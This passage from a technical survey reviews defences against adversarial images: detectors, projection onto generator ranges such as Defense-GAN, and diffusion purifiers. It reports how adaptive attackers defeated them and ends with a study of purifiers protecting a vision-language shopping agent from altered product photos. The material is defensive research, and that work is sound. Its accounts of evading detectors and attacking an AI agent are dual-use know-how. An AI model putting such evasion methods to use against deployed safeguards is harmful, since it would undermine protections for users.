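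CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 499 of them are no more probable than x, the p-value of x is 500/50,001, or about 0.01. For an input from the same distribution as the training images, every rank is equally likely, so rejecting inputs with p-values up to 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. That rate could be wrong if the model had memorised its training images and gave them unusually high probabilities, but the p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

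The adversarial examples came from attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 8/255. The PixelCNN typically gave them probabilities several orders of magnitude below those of clean images, although it was trained without adversarial examples or access to the classifier. The test worked best on attacks that make larger changes. Examples from DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, differed less from clean images, but still clearly.

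Random noise with the same budget also produced low p-values, although it reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%. The test therefore detects that an image has been disturbed but cannot tell a harmless disturbance from an attack. Song and colleagues also observed that changes are easy to detect with the PixelCNN only if they lower an image's probability.

### Why high likelihood proves little

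A generative model can assign a high likelihood to an image that doesn't resemble its training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and found that it assigned higher likelihoods on average to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the test images 3.464. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

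The difference of 1.075 bits applies to each of 3,072 pixel values, so it adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gives a typical house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a typical picture of the kind it was trained on. VAEs and PixelCNNs also gave house numbers higher density than CIFAR-10 images. But a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the factor by which a flow stretches or shrinks volume, because it accounted for most of the difference in likelihood that favored the house numbers. But flows with a constant volume factor also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers. After analyzing these flows, the researchers attributed the effect to the mean and variance of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model's density.

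A simple model shows how variance can do this. Suppose an "image" consists of 3,072 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, so its length is nearly always close to 55. The density is highest at the all-zero image, which the model would almost never produce. Images whose numbers have half the standard deviation lie closer to zero than ordinary samples, and their density is typically about 10⁵⁰⁰ times as high. A set of images that varies less than the training data can therefore score higher.

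PixelDefend's test rejects only improbable images, so with a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 it would accept most house numbers. A typicality test might fix this by rejecting images whose likelihood is either unusually low or unusually high. In the normal example, this would catch the all-zero image. But it would accept an image with one entry of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else, because that image has exactly the same density as a sample of typical length. An adversarial example likewise needs only a typical likelihood to pass. Beadini and Masi's attack kept a classifier's energy near its natural level and still reduced accuracy to zero, which shows that having to match a single number need not make an attack much weaker.

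Another repair is to divide the likelihood by the likelihood under a second model, trained on altered images, so that features common to both cancel out. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested several versions of this ratio on images of house numbers, with models trained on CIFAR-10. For one version, the area under the ROC curve was 0.947 at normal brightness, 0.995 when the house numbers were much darker, and 0.312 when they were much brighter. At 0.312, the house numbers usually get *less* suspicious scores than the CIFAR-10 pictures. The paper's own method was more stable, with areas between 0.807 and 0.965.

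These experiments used whole datasets the model wasn't trained on, not adversarial examples, and a low likelihood can still be a useful warning. But if a model can produce every image, distance from its range can't catch a bad image that gets a high likelihood.

### Discriminators and hidden features

A GAN's discriminator learns to tell real images from the generator's output, so it can also serve as a detector of sorts. Santhanam and Grnarova (*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, 2018) used the discriminator's score to detect five kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 and on images of digits, clothing and house numbers. Adversarial examples consistently scored lower than real images, and the attacks that did the most damage to the classifier tended to score lowest.

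It is not obvious why a discriminator should detect adversarial examples, because it is trained to tell real images from generated ones, and an adversarial example is neither. In a toy experiment with two clusters of points, the discriminator also gave high scores to regions where it had seen no data. Santhanam and Grnarova acknowledge that their argument relies on the observation that common attacks don't land in such regions. An attacker might find these regions by searching for them.

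They suggest setting the threshold at the average score of some known adversarial examples. If the scores are spread symmetrically around their average, half of those examples go undetected. Some real CIFAR-10 images also had low scores, and a sample of these contained patches and unnatural-looking artefacts.

Other tests inspect the values inside the classifier. Let F(x) be the output of its last hidden layer. A kernel density detector compares F(x) with the outputs for training images s that carry the label the classifier has just assigned:

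density(x) = average over s of exp(−‖F(x) − F(s)‖² / σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. The method is meant to catch a cat misclassified as "guacamole" because the cat's features should still lie far from those of real guacamole. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that the method worked for digits. On CIFAR-10, however, 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector.

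A related test uses local intrinsic dimension, which one can estimate from the distances r₁, …, rₖ to an input's k nearest neighbours:

dimension = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ/rₖ))

A point off the manifold is at similar distances from all its neighbours, so the ratios are close to 1 and the estimate is large. For example, with many evenly spaced neighbours on the unit circle, all within 0.15 of (1, 0) along the circle, the estimate is about 1 for (1, 0) and about 6 for the altered image (1.2, 0), although the plane has only two dimensions. Detectors used in practice compute the estimate from a network's hidden values, so they work only if the attack moves those values off the manifold of natural ones.

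### False alarms

Adversarial examples are rare in most settings, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector catches 90% of them. Among 100,000 images, it catches 90 of the 100 adversarial examples.

| False-alarm rate | Natural images flagged | Share of flagged images that are adversarial |
|---|---|---|
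| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, someone checking the flagged images by hand will look at about 56 for every real attack. Carlini and Wagner recommend that papers report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, because overall accuracy can hide this problem.

The base rate of adversarial images can also change quickly, because the attacker controls it. If 1 image in 10 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, two thirds of the images it flags are adversarial. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 22 attempts passes is about 90%.

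False alarms are also concentrated among natural images that the generative model covers badly, such as the faces with darker skin or glasses that a GAN trained on celebrity photographs failed to reproduce. Suppose such images make up 5% of the total, and the detector rejects 60% of them and 2% of all other images. The overall false-alarm rate would be only about 5%, but the detector would reject most pictures of people in the badly covered group.

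### Attackers who know the detector

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was present, because the original tests had used weak attacks. For example, one detector, a network that takes the classifier's hidden layers as input, detected 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81%, with 28% false alarms.

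All ten detectors failed against an attacker with full knowledge. Five made the classifier no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped substantially, but only on simple data. The next table gives the average ℓ2 length of a successful adversarial change for some of the ten.

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network trained to recognise attacks | digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
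| Network that reads hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Random dropout | digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Random dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Changes of around 3.8 were becoming visible on digits, but even changes of 1.1 remained imperceptible on CIFAR-10. The dropout detector switches off random units in the classifier and measures how much the classifier's outputs vary. It was the only detector Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken.

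The detectors fail because they add only one more condition to the attacker's search. The image must score as natural as well as fool the classifier, and images that do both turned out to exist close to nearly every original. A detector that is a neural network also has adversarial examples.

One of the ten methods detected a real off-manifold signal but gave little protection. It used principal component analysis, and adversarial digits differed strongly from natural ones in the directions in which natural digits vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the pixels at the border of the image, which are almost always black in natural digits but slightly brighter after an ordinary attack. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. Even on digits, an attacker doesn't need to change the image in those directions, because adversarial examples also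 exist in the directions where natural digits vary most.

A failed attack is also only weak evidence that a detector is robust. The dropout detector still detected 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. A second attack, better suited to the detector's randomness, succeeded 98% of the time.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit on how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, not identify what the image really shows. Call a detector robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. One can turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust on x up to distance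 ε/2.

If the detector accepts the input x′, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, it looks for any accepted image within ε/2 of x′ and returns that image's label. To see why this works, suppose x′ is at most ε/2 from the clean image x.

1. If the detector accepts x′, its label is correct, because x′ is within ε of x.
2. If it rejects x′, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself is an accepted image within ε/2 of x′.
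3. The search may find some other accepted image, but that image is within ε/2 of x′ and so within ε of x. Its label is therefore also correct.

For example, let images be points on a line, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 2. A detector accepts points within 0.1 of either and rejects the rest, so it is robust up to ε = 1.8. Given the input 0.9, the classifier searches from 0 to 1.8, finds accepted points only near 0 and answers "cat".

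Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The classifier also resembles one that projects its input onto a generator's range, with the accepted images in place of the range, and the factor of two arises in the same way in both.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust up to ε if it rejects any input within ε/2 of an image it labels differently. However, this detector also rejects clean images on which the original classifier was not robust.

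The reduction's main limit is that it ignores computing time. The classifier it builds has to search for an accepted image within a given distance, which is a non-convex problem and may be intractable for a deep network. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier, and it doesn't rule out a fast robust detector even if no fast robust classifier exists. It also doesn't extend computational hardness results from robust classification to detection, because the classifier it builds may be slow.

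Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Robust classification seems to be limited more by data than by computing power. For instance, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach perfect robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. If extra computation alone has not produced robust classifiers, a claim of robust detection at ε should be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at ε/2. This conclusion is a judgement about current methods and has not been proved.

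Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Many papers reported only error rates, so he bounded the robust error by adding up the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The table compares three of the claims with the best robust classifiers then available.

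| Detector | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (2018), local intrinsic dimension, digits, ℓ2 distance 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Miller and colleagues (2019), CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues (2021), CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |

Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and others used adaptive attacks that were probably too weak. Inadequate attacks cannot inflate the robustness reported for defences with a mathematical guarantee, and the results for these defences fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a detector certified up to an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 had 37% robust accuracy, and a classifier certified up to half that distance had 39%.

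### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors use better generative models, but those that examine one image at a time are still weak against adaptive attacks. A diffusion model can estimate the score of an image, which is the direction in which its log-density rises fastest. EPS-AD, a 2023 detector, adds noise to the input several times and averages the scores of the noisy versions. This average should differ between natural and adversarial images. The method requires no knowledge of the classifier or the attack. However, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) say in *USAD* that EPS-AD is vulnerable to adaptive attacks that use diffusion models.

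Detectors for a related task, recognising images made by diffusion models, have a similar weakness. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 cut the accuracy of three reconstruction-based detectors to nearly zero. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit et al., 2025) concludes that defences often work only against particular attacks and that none covers every threat.

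*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why tests on single images are limited. A perfect test requires a gap between the natural images and the images to be rejected, and adversarial examples leave no such gap. The alternative is to test a batch of images together, because many small deviations can show that the batch does not come from the natural distribution even if none is conclusive alone.

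A batch test measures the difference between the incoming batch and a reference set of clean images. It then mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times, and measures the difference again for each split. If the original difference exceeds 95% of the random ones, the test rejects the batch. This guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per batch, provided that clean batches come from the same distribution as the reference set.

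An early test of this kind used maximum mean discrepancy, which mainly compares the averages of the two sets after a nonlinear transformation. Carlini and Wagner found that it failed to detect a set of 100 adversarial digits, and even a set of 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Later versions apply maximum mean discrepancy to the classifier's hidden features and do much better, but still need large batches. The version that Zhou and colleagues used as their main baseline detected 29% of adversarial batches of 10 images and 83% of batches of 50.

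USAD replaces this measure with two others. One compares how widely the features spread in the two sets, because images pushed off the manifold may be more or less dispersed than natural ones. The other adds random noise to each image and compares how the features change, because adversarial examples tend to lie near a decision boundary, where features are less stable under noise. On CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the combined test detected every batch of 10 adversarial images.

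Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who know the method and try to fool the classifier while keeping the measured difference small. The table gives the share of adversarial batches each test detected when the attack targeted that test.

| Images in the batch | Spread only | Response to noise only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 39% | 82% |
| 20 | 33% | 71% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 61% | 91% | 100% |

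The combined test holds up far better than the 2017 detectors did. It also does not conflict with Tramèr's theorem, which concerns detectors that test single images. But the figures come from one family of adaptive attacks, designed by the defence's own developers, and the dropout detector also looked fairly strong until Carlini and Wagner tried a second attack.

These figures also apply only to batches in which every image is adversarial. When Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images with ordinary PGD examples in batches of 50, the combined test detected 90% of batches that were 60% clean but only 35% of those that were 80% clean. The spread measure alone detected 78% of the latter, but it is also the easiest measure for an adaptive attacker to suppress. An attacker who needs only one image to get through could hide it among 49 clean ones, and the batch would look almost entirely natural.

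If 1 image in 1,000 is adversarial and the attacks arrive at random, only about 5% of batches of 50 contain any adversarial example, and practically none contain ten. Batch tests are therefore suited to detecting a concentrated attack, such as a flood of altered images from one source. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on batches of 50 raises about one false alarm per 1,000 clean images, compared with 50 for a test on single images. But each alarm covers 50 images and does not identify the adversarial ones. Harmless changes, perhaps as small as a new camera lens, can also trigger an alarm because the test checks for a change in the distribution of images, whatever the cause.

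## Does projecting an image onto the range restore the right label?

A detector only has to reject an adversarial example. A more ambitious defence tries to undo the change, by replacing the input with the closest image that a generator can produce and classifying that image instead. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, call this approach invert-and-classify. It has three steps:

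1. Search for the code z* whose image G(z*) is closest to the input x.
2. Reject x if ‖G(z*) − x‖ ≥ η, where η is a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, return C(G(z*)), the label that the classifier C gives to the projection.

Projection can restore the right label. For example, the linear classifier with weights (1, 5) mislabels the altered point (1, −0.25). If the generator's range is the horizontal axis, the point projects to (1, 0), which the classifier labels correctly.

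### Defense-GAN's results

The best-known version is Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, which classifies the projection without first rejecting distant inputs. It works with any classifier, needs no retraining and makes no assumption about the type of attack. Samangouei and colleagues cite a result that the average distance from natural images to the range shrinks to zero if the GAN has enough capacity and its training converges to the data distribution. Clean images would then pass through almost unchanged. Adversarial changes follow a different distribution from the training data, so they expected projection to reduce these changes.

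Their first results were impressive. The table gives the accuracy of one classifier under white-box attacks, with FGSM changing each pixel value by up to 0.3.

| Images and attack | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, FGSM | 0.997 | 0.217 | 0.988 |
| Digits, Carlini–Wagner | 0.997 | 0.141 | 0.989 |
| Clothing, FGSM | 0.934 | 0.102 | 0.879 |

In the first of these tests, MagNet reached 0.191 and a classifier with adversarial training 0.651.

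But in the same paper, black-box attackers, who could not see inside this classifier, did more damage than white-box attackers with the same budget. They reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to between 0.91 and 0.93 on digits and between 0.48 and 0.59 on clothing. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge, so a white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a black-box one. The paper's white-box attacks must therefore have missed some adversarial examples.

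Samangouei and colleagues describe the likely reason. To follow the gradient of the loss, an attacker has to trace it back through all 200 steps of the search for z*. When they shortened the search to 25 steps, accuracy under FGSM fell from 0.988 to 0.947. They concluded that a longer search makes the defence more robust, but the result fits equally well with a longer search making the gradient less useful to the attacker.

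*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as a general problem. A defence obfuscates gradients if it makes them missing, wrong or useless without removing the adversarial examples. One sign is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one. Another is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, since an attacker who can turn the image into something else entirely can fool any classifier. The Carlini–Wagner attack on Defense-GAN had no such limit, yet it fooled even the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found obfuscated gradients in seven. They broke six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly.

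### Adversarial examples that a perfect projection keeps

Athalye and colleagues found images inside the generator's range that the classifier mislabelled even though they were close to real digits. Projecting such an image returns the same image, at distance zero, so it passes the rejection test and the classifier makes the same mistake. A longer search or more restarts cannot help. The linear example avoids this problem only because its classifier makes no mistakes on the horizontal axis.

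These adversarial examples were not much further from the original digits than ordinary ones, with an average ℓ2 distance of about 2.1 compared with 1.45 for ordinary attacks on the undefended classifier. As we saw earlier, to defeat a perfect projection, a change in any direction must be at least half as long as the shortest label-changing one within the range. Half of 2.1 is 1.05, so on average this guaranteed minimum is smaller than the change needed to fool the classifier with no defense.

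The real Defense-GAN often labelled these images correctly, but only because its search is imperfect. Given an image in the range, the search often settles on a different one. This error made the defence harder to break. Athalye and colleagues designed a second attack for this imperfect search, and it cut accuracy on digits to 55%. With the same budget, Jalal and colleagues later cut accuracy to 3% against a search with 20,000 steps and 20 restarts, and to 5% against Defense-GAN's original, much shorter search.

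The limit on changes in these tests was an ℓ2 length of about 4.0, at which changes to digits start to become visible. Defense-GAN had appeared to withstand FGSM almost perfectly with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, which can produce a change of length 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. A change about half as long did far more damage when the attacker took the defence into account.

PixelDefend also proved less robust than reported. It detects suspicious images and purifies them by searching for a more probable image within the perturbation budget. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

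### The robust manifold defence

If a classifier makes mistakes inside the range, one remedy is to train it there. Jalal and colleagues look for pairs of codes whose images are close together but get very different answers, and train the classifier to answer them alike. They choose the classifier's weights θ to minimise

μ × P(θ) + (1 − μ) × (average loss on the labelled training images)

where P(θ) is the worst disagreement over pairs of codes:

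P(θ) = max loss(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))), over all z, z′ with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + 2ε

The number μ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker's budget is ε, and η is a tolerance for representation error, chosen so that natural images lie within η of the range. P(θ) doesn't use labels, because it only compares the classifier's two outputs.

The limit 2η + 2ε comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacker changes a natural image x to x′, at most ε away.

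1. The projection p of x is within η of x.
2. It is therefore within η + ε of x′. The projection p′ of x′ is at least as close to x′ as p is, so it is also within η + ε of x′.
3. Going from p to x, then to x′ and then to p′ covers at most η + ε + (η + ε) = 2η + 2ε.

So the codes of p and p′ are among the pairs in P(θ). If P(θ) is small, a classifier that first projects its input gives nearly the same answer for x and x′. If the defence also rejects inputs further than η from the range, the limit tightens to 2η + ε. This tighter limit holds even if the search misses the closest image, as long as the image it returns is within η of the input.

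Jalal and colleagues argue that a small P(θ) also protects a classifier that does *not* project its input, which is false. The earlier classifier that errs only at points more than 1.1 from the origin gives the same answer on the whole circle, so P(θ) = 0, but it mislabels (1.2, 0). The claim would need the further assumption that the classifier's answer changes little between an image and its projection.

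In the digit experiments, ordinary adversarial training covered changes that move an image out of the range. Jalal and colleagues started with an adversarially trained classifier, trained it for one step on 50 pairs from a VAE, and then resumed adversarial training for five passes through the data. They repeated the last two stages about ten times. The next table gives accuracy on test digits under PGD. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was the best method at the time.

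| ℓ2 budget | Adversarial training | TRADES | With pairs of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs help because they are new images. Ordinary adversarial training eventually reached 100% robust accuracy on the training digits but levelled off at about 90% on the test digits.

In the second row, where the budget rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the other two classifiers lost 14 and 22 points, but the new one lost only one. Athalye and colleagues list an attack that hardly improves with a larger budget as another sign of obfuscated gradients. Jalal and colleagues tested this classifier only with PGD, so a different kind of attack might find many more errors.

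The method also depends on a good generator. If the generator misses natural digits by as much as the VAE of Bora and colleagues did, about 0.07 per pixel, then η is about 2. With ε = 1.5, the classifier has to give the same answer for images up to 7 apart, compared with 3 for a perfect generator, even though some images that close show different numerals. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that a poor generator can make the classifier overly defensive. They also found that training on too many pairs could make the classifier fit quirks of the generator and guess at random.

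On celebrity faces, a gender classifier gave different labels to the two images in 57% of pairs, and similar training reduced this to 22%. The two images often differed in meaningful ways, such as facial hair, so some of the original disagreement may have been reasonable.

### Diffusion purification

In 2022, Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, which replaces the search for a code with a diffusion model. It adds random noise to the input and then uses the model to remove it. The noise should mask the adversarial change, and the model should fill in natural detail.

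*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) summarises a proof by Nie and colleagues that the distributions of noisy natural images and noisy adversarial images converge as the noise increases. With enough noise, a good diffusion model therefore returns a natural image in either case. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the result belongs to the same class as the original.

Purification with a diffusion model relies on which images are probable, whereas projection relies on which images the model can produce. A diffusion model that works on pixels can produce practically every image, so projecting onto its range would change nothing. Purification is also random. In the circle example, projection always sends (1.2, 0) to (1, 0). If we instead add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each coordinate and then move the result to the nearest point on the circle, it typically lands about 10°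 from (1, 0), at a different place each time. A point already on the circle moves by a similar angle.

Purification can restore the right label to an adversarial example inside the range, which a perfect projection would leave unchanged. But an attacker can look for an image that usually still gets the wrong label after purification adds and removes noise.

The noise level involves a trade-off, which we can calculate in a small example. Suppose the first value of every natural image is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the second value varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker changes only the second value. An ideal one-step denoiser returns the average of all natural images, weighted by how likely each is given the noisy input. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the denoiser multiplies the second value by

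0.1² / (0.1² + σ²)

and gets the class wrong if the noise has pushed the first value past zero.

| Noise σ | Share of the adversarial change that remains | Chance of returning the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 50% | practically zero |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1% | 16% |

For the classifier with weights (1, 5) and the altered image (1, −0.25), noise of 0.05 is too weak, because the purified image lies on the decision boundary on average. With noise of 0.3, the average score is 0.875, well on the correct side. Stronger noise removes more of the adversarial change but also produces more images of the wrong class.

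The attacker can exploit this second effect by changing the first value instead. Lowering it from 1 to 0.6 raises the chance of the wrong class from 0.04% to 2.3% at σ = 0.3, and from 2.3% to 12% at σ = 0.5.

The same thing happens with photographs. Nguyen and colleagues purified a photograph of a panda with a bamboo stick, using the same type of diffusion model as DiffPure. At a noise level of 4 on their scale, the model preserved the stick poorly, and at 16 the panda was unrecognisable.

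Their own method, NADD, allows more noise by pulling the image back towards the input while the model denoises it. The target is

x + u

where u has a random direction and a length between two limits. If the target were too close to x, the model could rebuild the adversarial change, and if it were too far away, the object in the picture could be lost. A random direction is a sensible choice because, as Szegedy and colleagues found, random changes do much less harm than adversarial ones.

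With NADD, an ImageNet classifier had 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, about two points more than with the best earlier purifier. NADD took 1.08 seconds per image instead of 47.

### Stricter tests of diffusion purifiers

The early scores of diffusion purifiers, like Defense-GAN's, were too high, and for a similar reason. Computing an exact gradient through hundreds of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used an approximation. Lee and Kim showed in 2023 that this approximation can overstate robust accuracy.

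*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces figures from Lee and Kim's re-evaluation on ImageNet with an attack budget of 4/255. DiffPure had 75.48% accuracy on clean images and 38.71% under attack. Lee and Kim's improved purifier raised accuracy under attack to 42.15% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 66.21%. In a small test of their own, Räber and colleagues attacked the improved purifier with a budget of 8/255, and its accuracy fell to about 20%.

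Different purifiers also share weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples for one diffusion purifier and tested them on eight others, including simple filters, JPEG compression and DiffPure. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, although the attack used no information about the purifier it was tested on.

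The attack had full access to the classifier, which was the same ordinary network behind every purifier. An attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse. Still, the result undermines defences that keep their purifier secret, such as MagNet, which chooses randomly among several autoencoders.

### Realistic copies in place of the original

A purifier seldom returns the original image. Projection onto a generative model's range misses it by at least the representation error, and diffusion purification gives a different result on each run. NADD aims to keep its output at least a minimum distance from the input. Restoring the right label must therefore depend on something other than recovering the original pixels.

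Räber and colleagues argue that realism is a large part of the answer. They studied purifiers that compress an image and then decompress it, which discards fine detail along with some of the adversarial change. Two quantities describe such a model:

- distortion is the average distance between an image and its decompressed copy;
- realism measures how closely the distribution of copies matches the distribution of natural images.

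Realism is a property of a model's outputs as a group, so a model that ignored its input and returned a random photograph would have perfect realism but be useless to a classifier. A useful purifier must produce realistic images that also keep the main content of the input. For example, if compression has removed the texture of some leaves, a realistic model generates a plausible new texture. The new detail can mask what remains of the adversarial change, and the classifier receives the kind of image it was trained on.

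To test this, Räber and colleagues used CRDR, a compression network with adjustable realism. They attacked it together with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, using PGD with a budget of 4/255 and increasing numbers of steps.

| Attack | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 steps | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 steps | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 400 steps | 7.7% | 19.2% |

High realism helped at every stage, only partly because it improved accuracy on clean images. After 400 steps, the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy, while the low-realism version kept 17%.

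Räber and colleagues also checked whether obfuscated gradients could explain the difference. Another compression model, Hyperprior, did have obfuscated gradients. Its accuracy was 79% against an attack that used its true gradients but 1% against one that used gradients from a network trained to imitate it. CRDR's accuracy did not collapse in this way. The loss was about equally rough for CRDR's two versions, so realism did not seem to hide the gradient. However, the loss for both versions was about six times rougher than for the classifier alone, so some obfuscation may affect both.

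The table also shows how much a score depends on the number of attack steps. At ten steps, CRDR looks nearly as robust as DiffPure, and Räber and colleagues compare the two at that setting. But CRDR lost almost half of its ten-step accuracy by step 400, and DiffPure's 38.71% may likewise be well above its accuracy under a longer attack.

### Purifiers for AI agents

Most tests of purifiers use small photographs of single objects. An AI shopping agent reads a whole web page, and anyone who supplies a picture for that page can alter the picture. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion purifiers in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. The agent had to choose a requested product from five on a page, and the attacker altered the photo of one wrong product. The budget was 64/255, so the changes were visible,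 but people could still recognise the products.

Lin and colleagues focused on a fast version of Divide-and-Conquer, a purifier that adds extra noise where the model's attention is strongest. They compared it with uniform noise and with JPEG compression. The table gives the agent's accuracy on 60 attacked pages.

| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|
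| Divide-and-Conquer | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Uniform noise, then denoising | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |

With so few pages, the figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 57.5% runs from 45% to 70%. Lin and colleagues regard the purifiers' scores against aware attackers as upper limits, because gradients through a random, multi-step purifier are hard to use. This applies especially to the version with more noise, whose 80.8% could mean that the noise defeats the attack or that it makes the gradient harder to follow. That version also lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the standard one.

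Directing the noise at particular regions made no clear difference. The overall noise level mattered much more, as tests with uniform noise show. The level here is a fraction of the diffusion model's full range of noise. The attackers did not know about the defence.

| Noise level | Clean pages | Attacked pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 91.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.175 | 90.5% | 75.0% |
| 0.2 | 89.0% | 85.0% |

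Up to this level, extra noise reduced accuracy on clean pages only slightly, probably because a product photo remains recognisable without its fine detail. Text depends more on that detail. Many purifiers first shrink the input to the 256 × 256 pixels that their diffusion model expects. When Lin and colleagues did this to photographs containing text, the agent's accuracy on questions about them fell by 35.7 points. When they instead purified the full-size image in overlapping tiles, accuracy fell by only 4.0 points with a vote over 20 purified copies of each image, and by 10.8 points with the scores of four copies averaged.

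These tests also show that a purifier can restore the right answer while leaving most of the adversarial change in place. For attacks that altered the photo in broad, smooth patterns, a median of 91% of the change's energy (its squared length) remained after Divide-and-Conquer, so the purifier must have disrupted the change's effect on the agent without removing it. This fits a suggestion by Liu and colleagues, cited by Lin and colleagues, that diffusion purifiers are robust mainly because of their randomness.

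### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up better under scrutiny. Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences of 2018, but a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and they could not disprove its developers' claims.

Wang and colleagues report more recent figures for four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They ran ten steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255, using only images that all the classifiers they compared had labelled correctly before the attack.

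| Classifier | Share of images that fooled it |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (2025) | 14.2% |
| ResNet-50 (2020) | 32.2% |
| Swin-B (2022) | 32.4% |
| ViT-B (2022) | 42.0% |

Adversarial examples made for one of these classifiers fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average, compared with 80.4% for the purifiers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the purifiers, because the attack on them ran for 40 steps instead of 10 and they all shared one classifier, whereas the adversarially trained classifiers differed from each other completely. But the attacks on individual classifiers in the table had full access to their targets and still succeeded much less often than the transferred attacks on purifiers.

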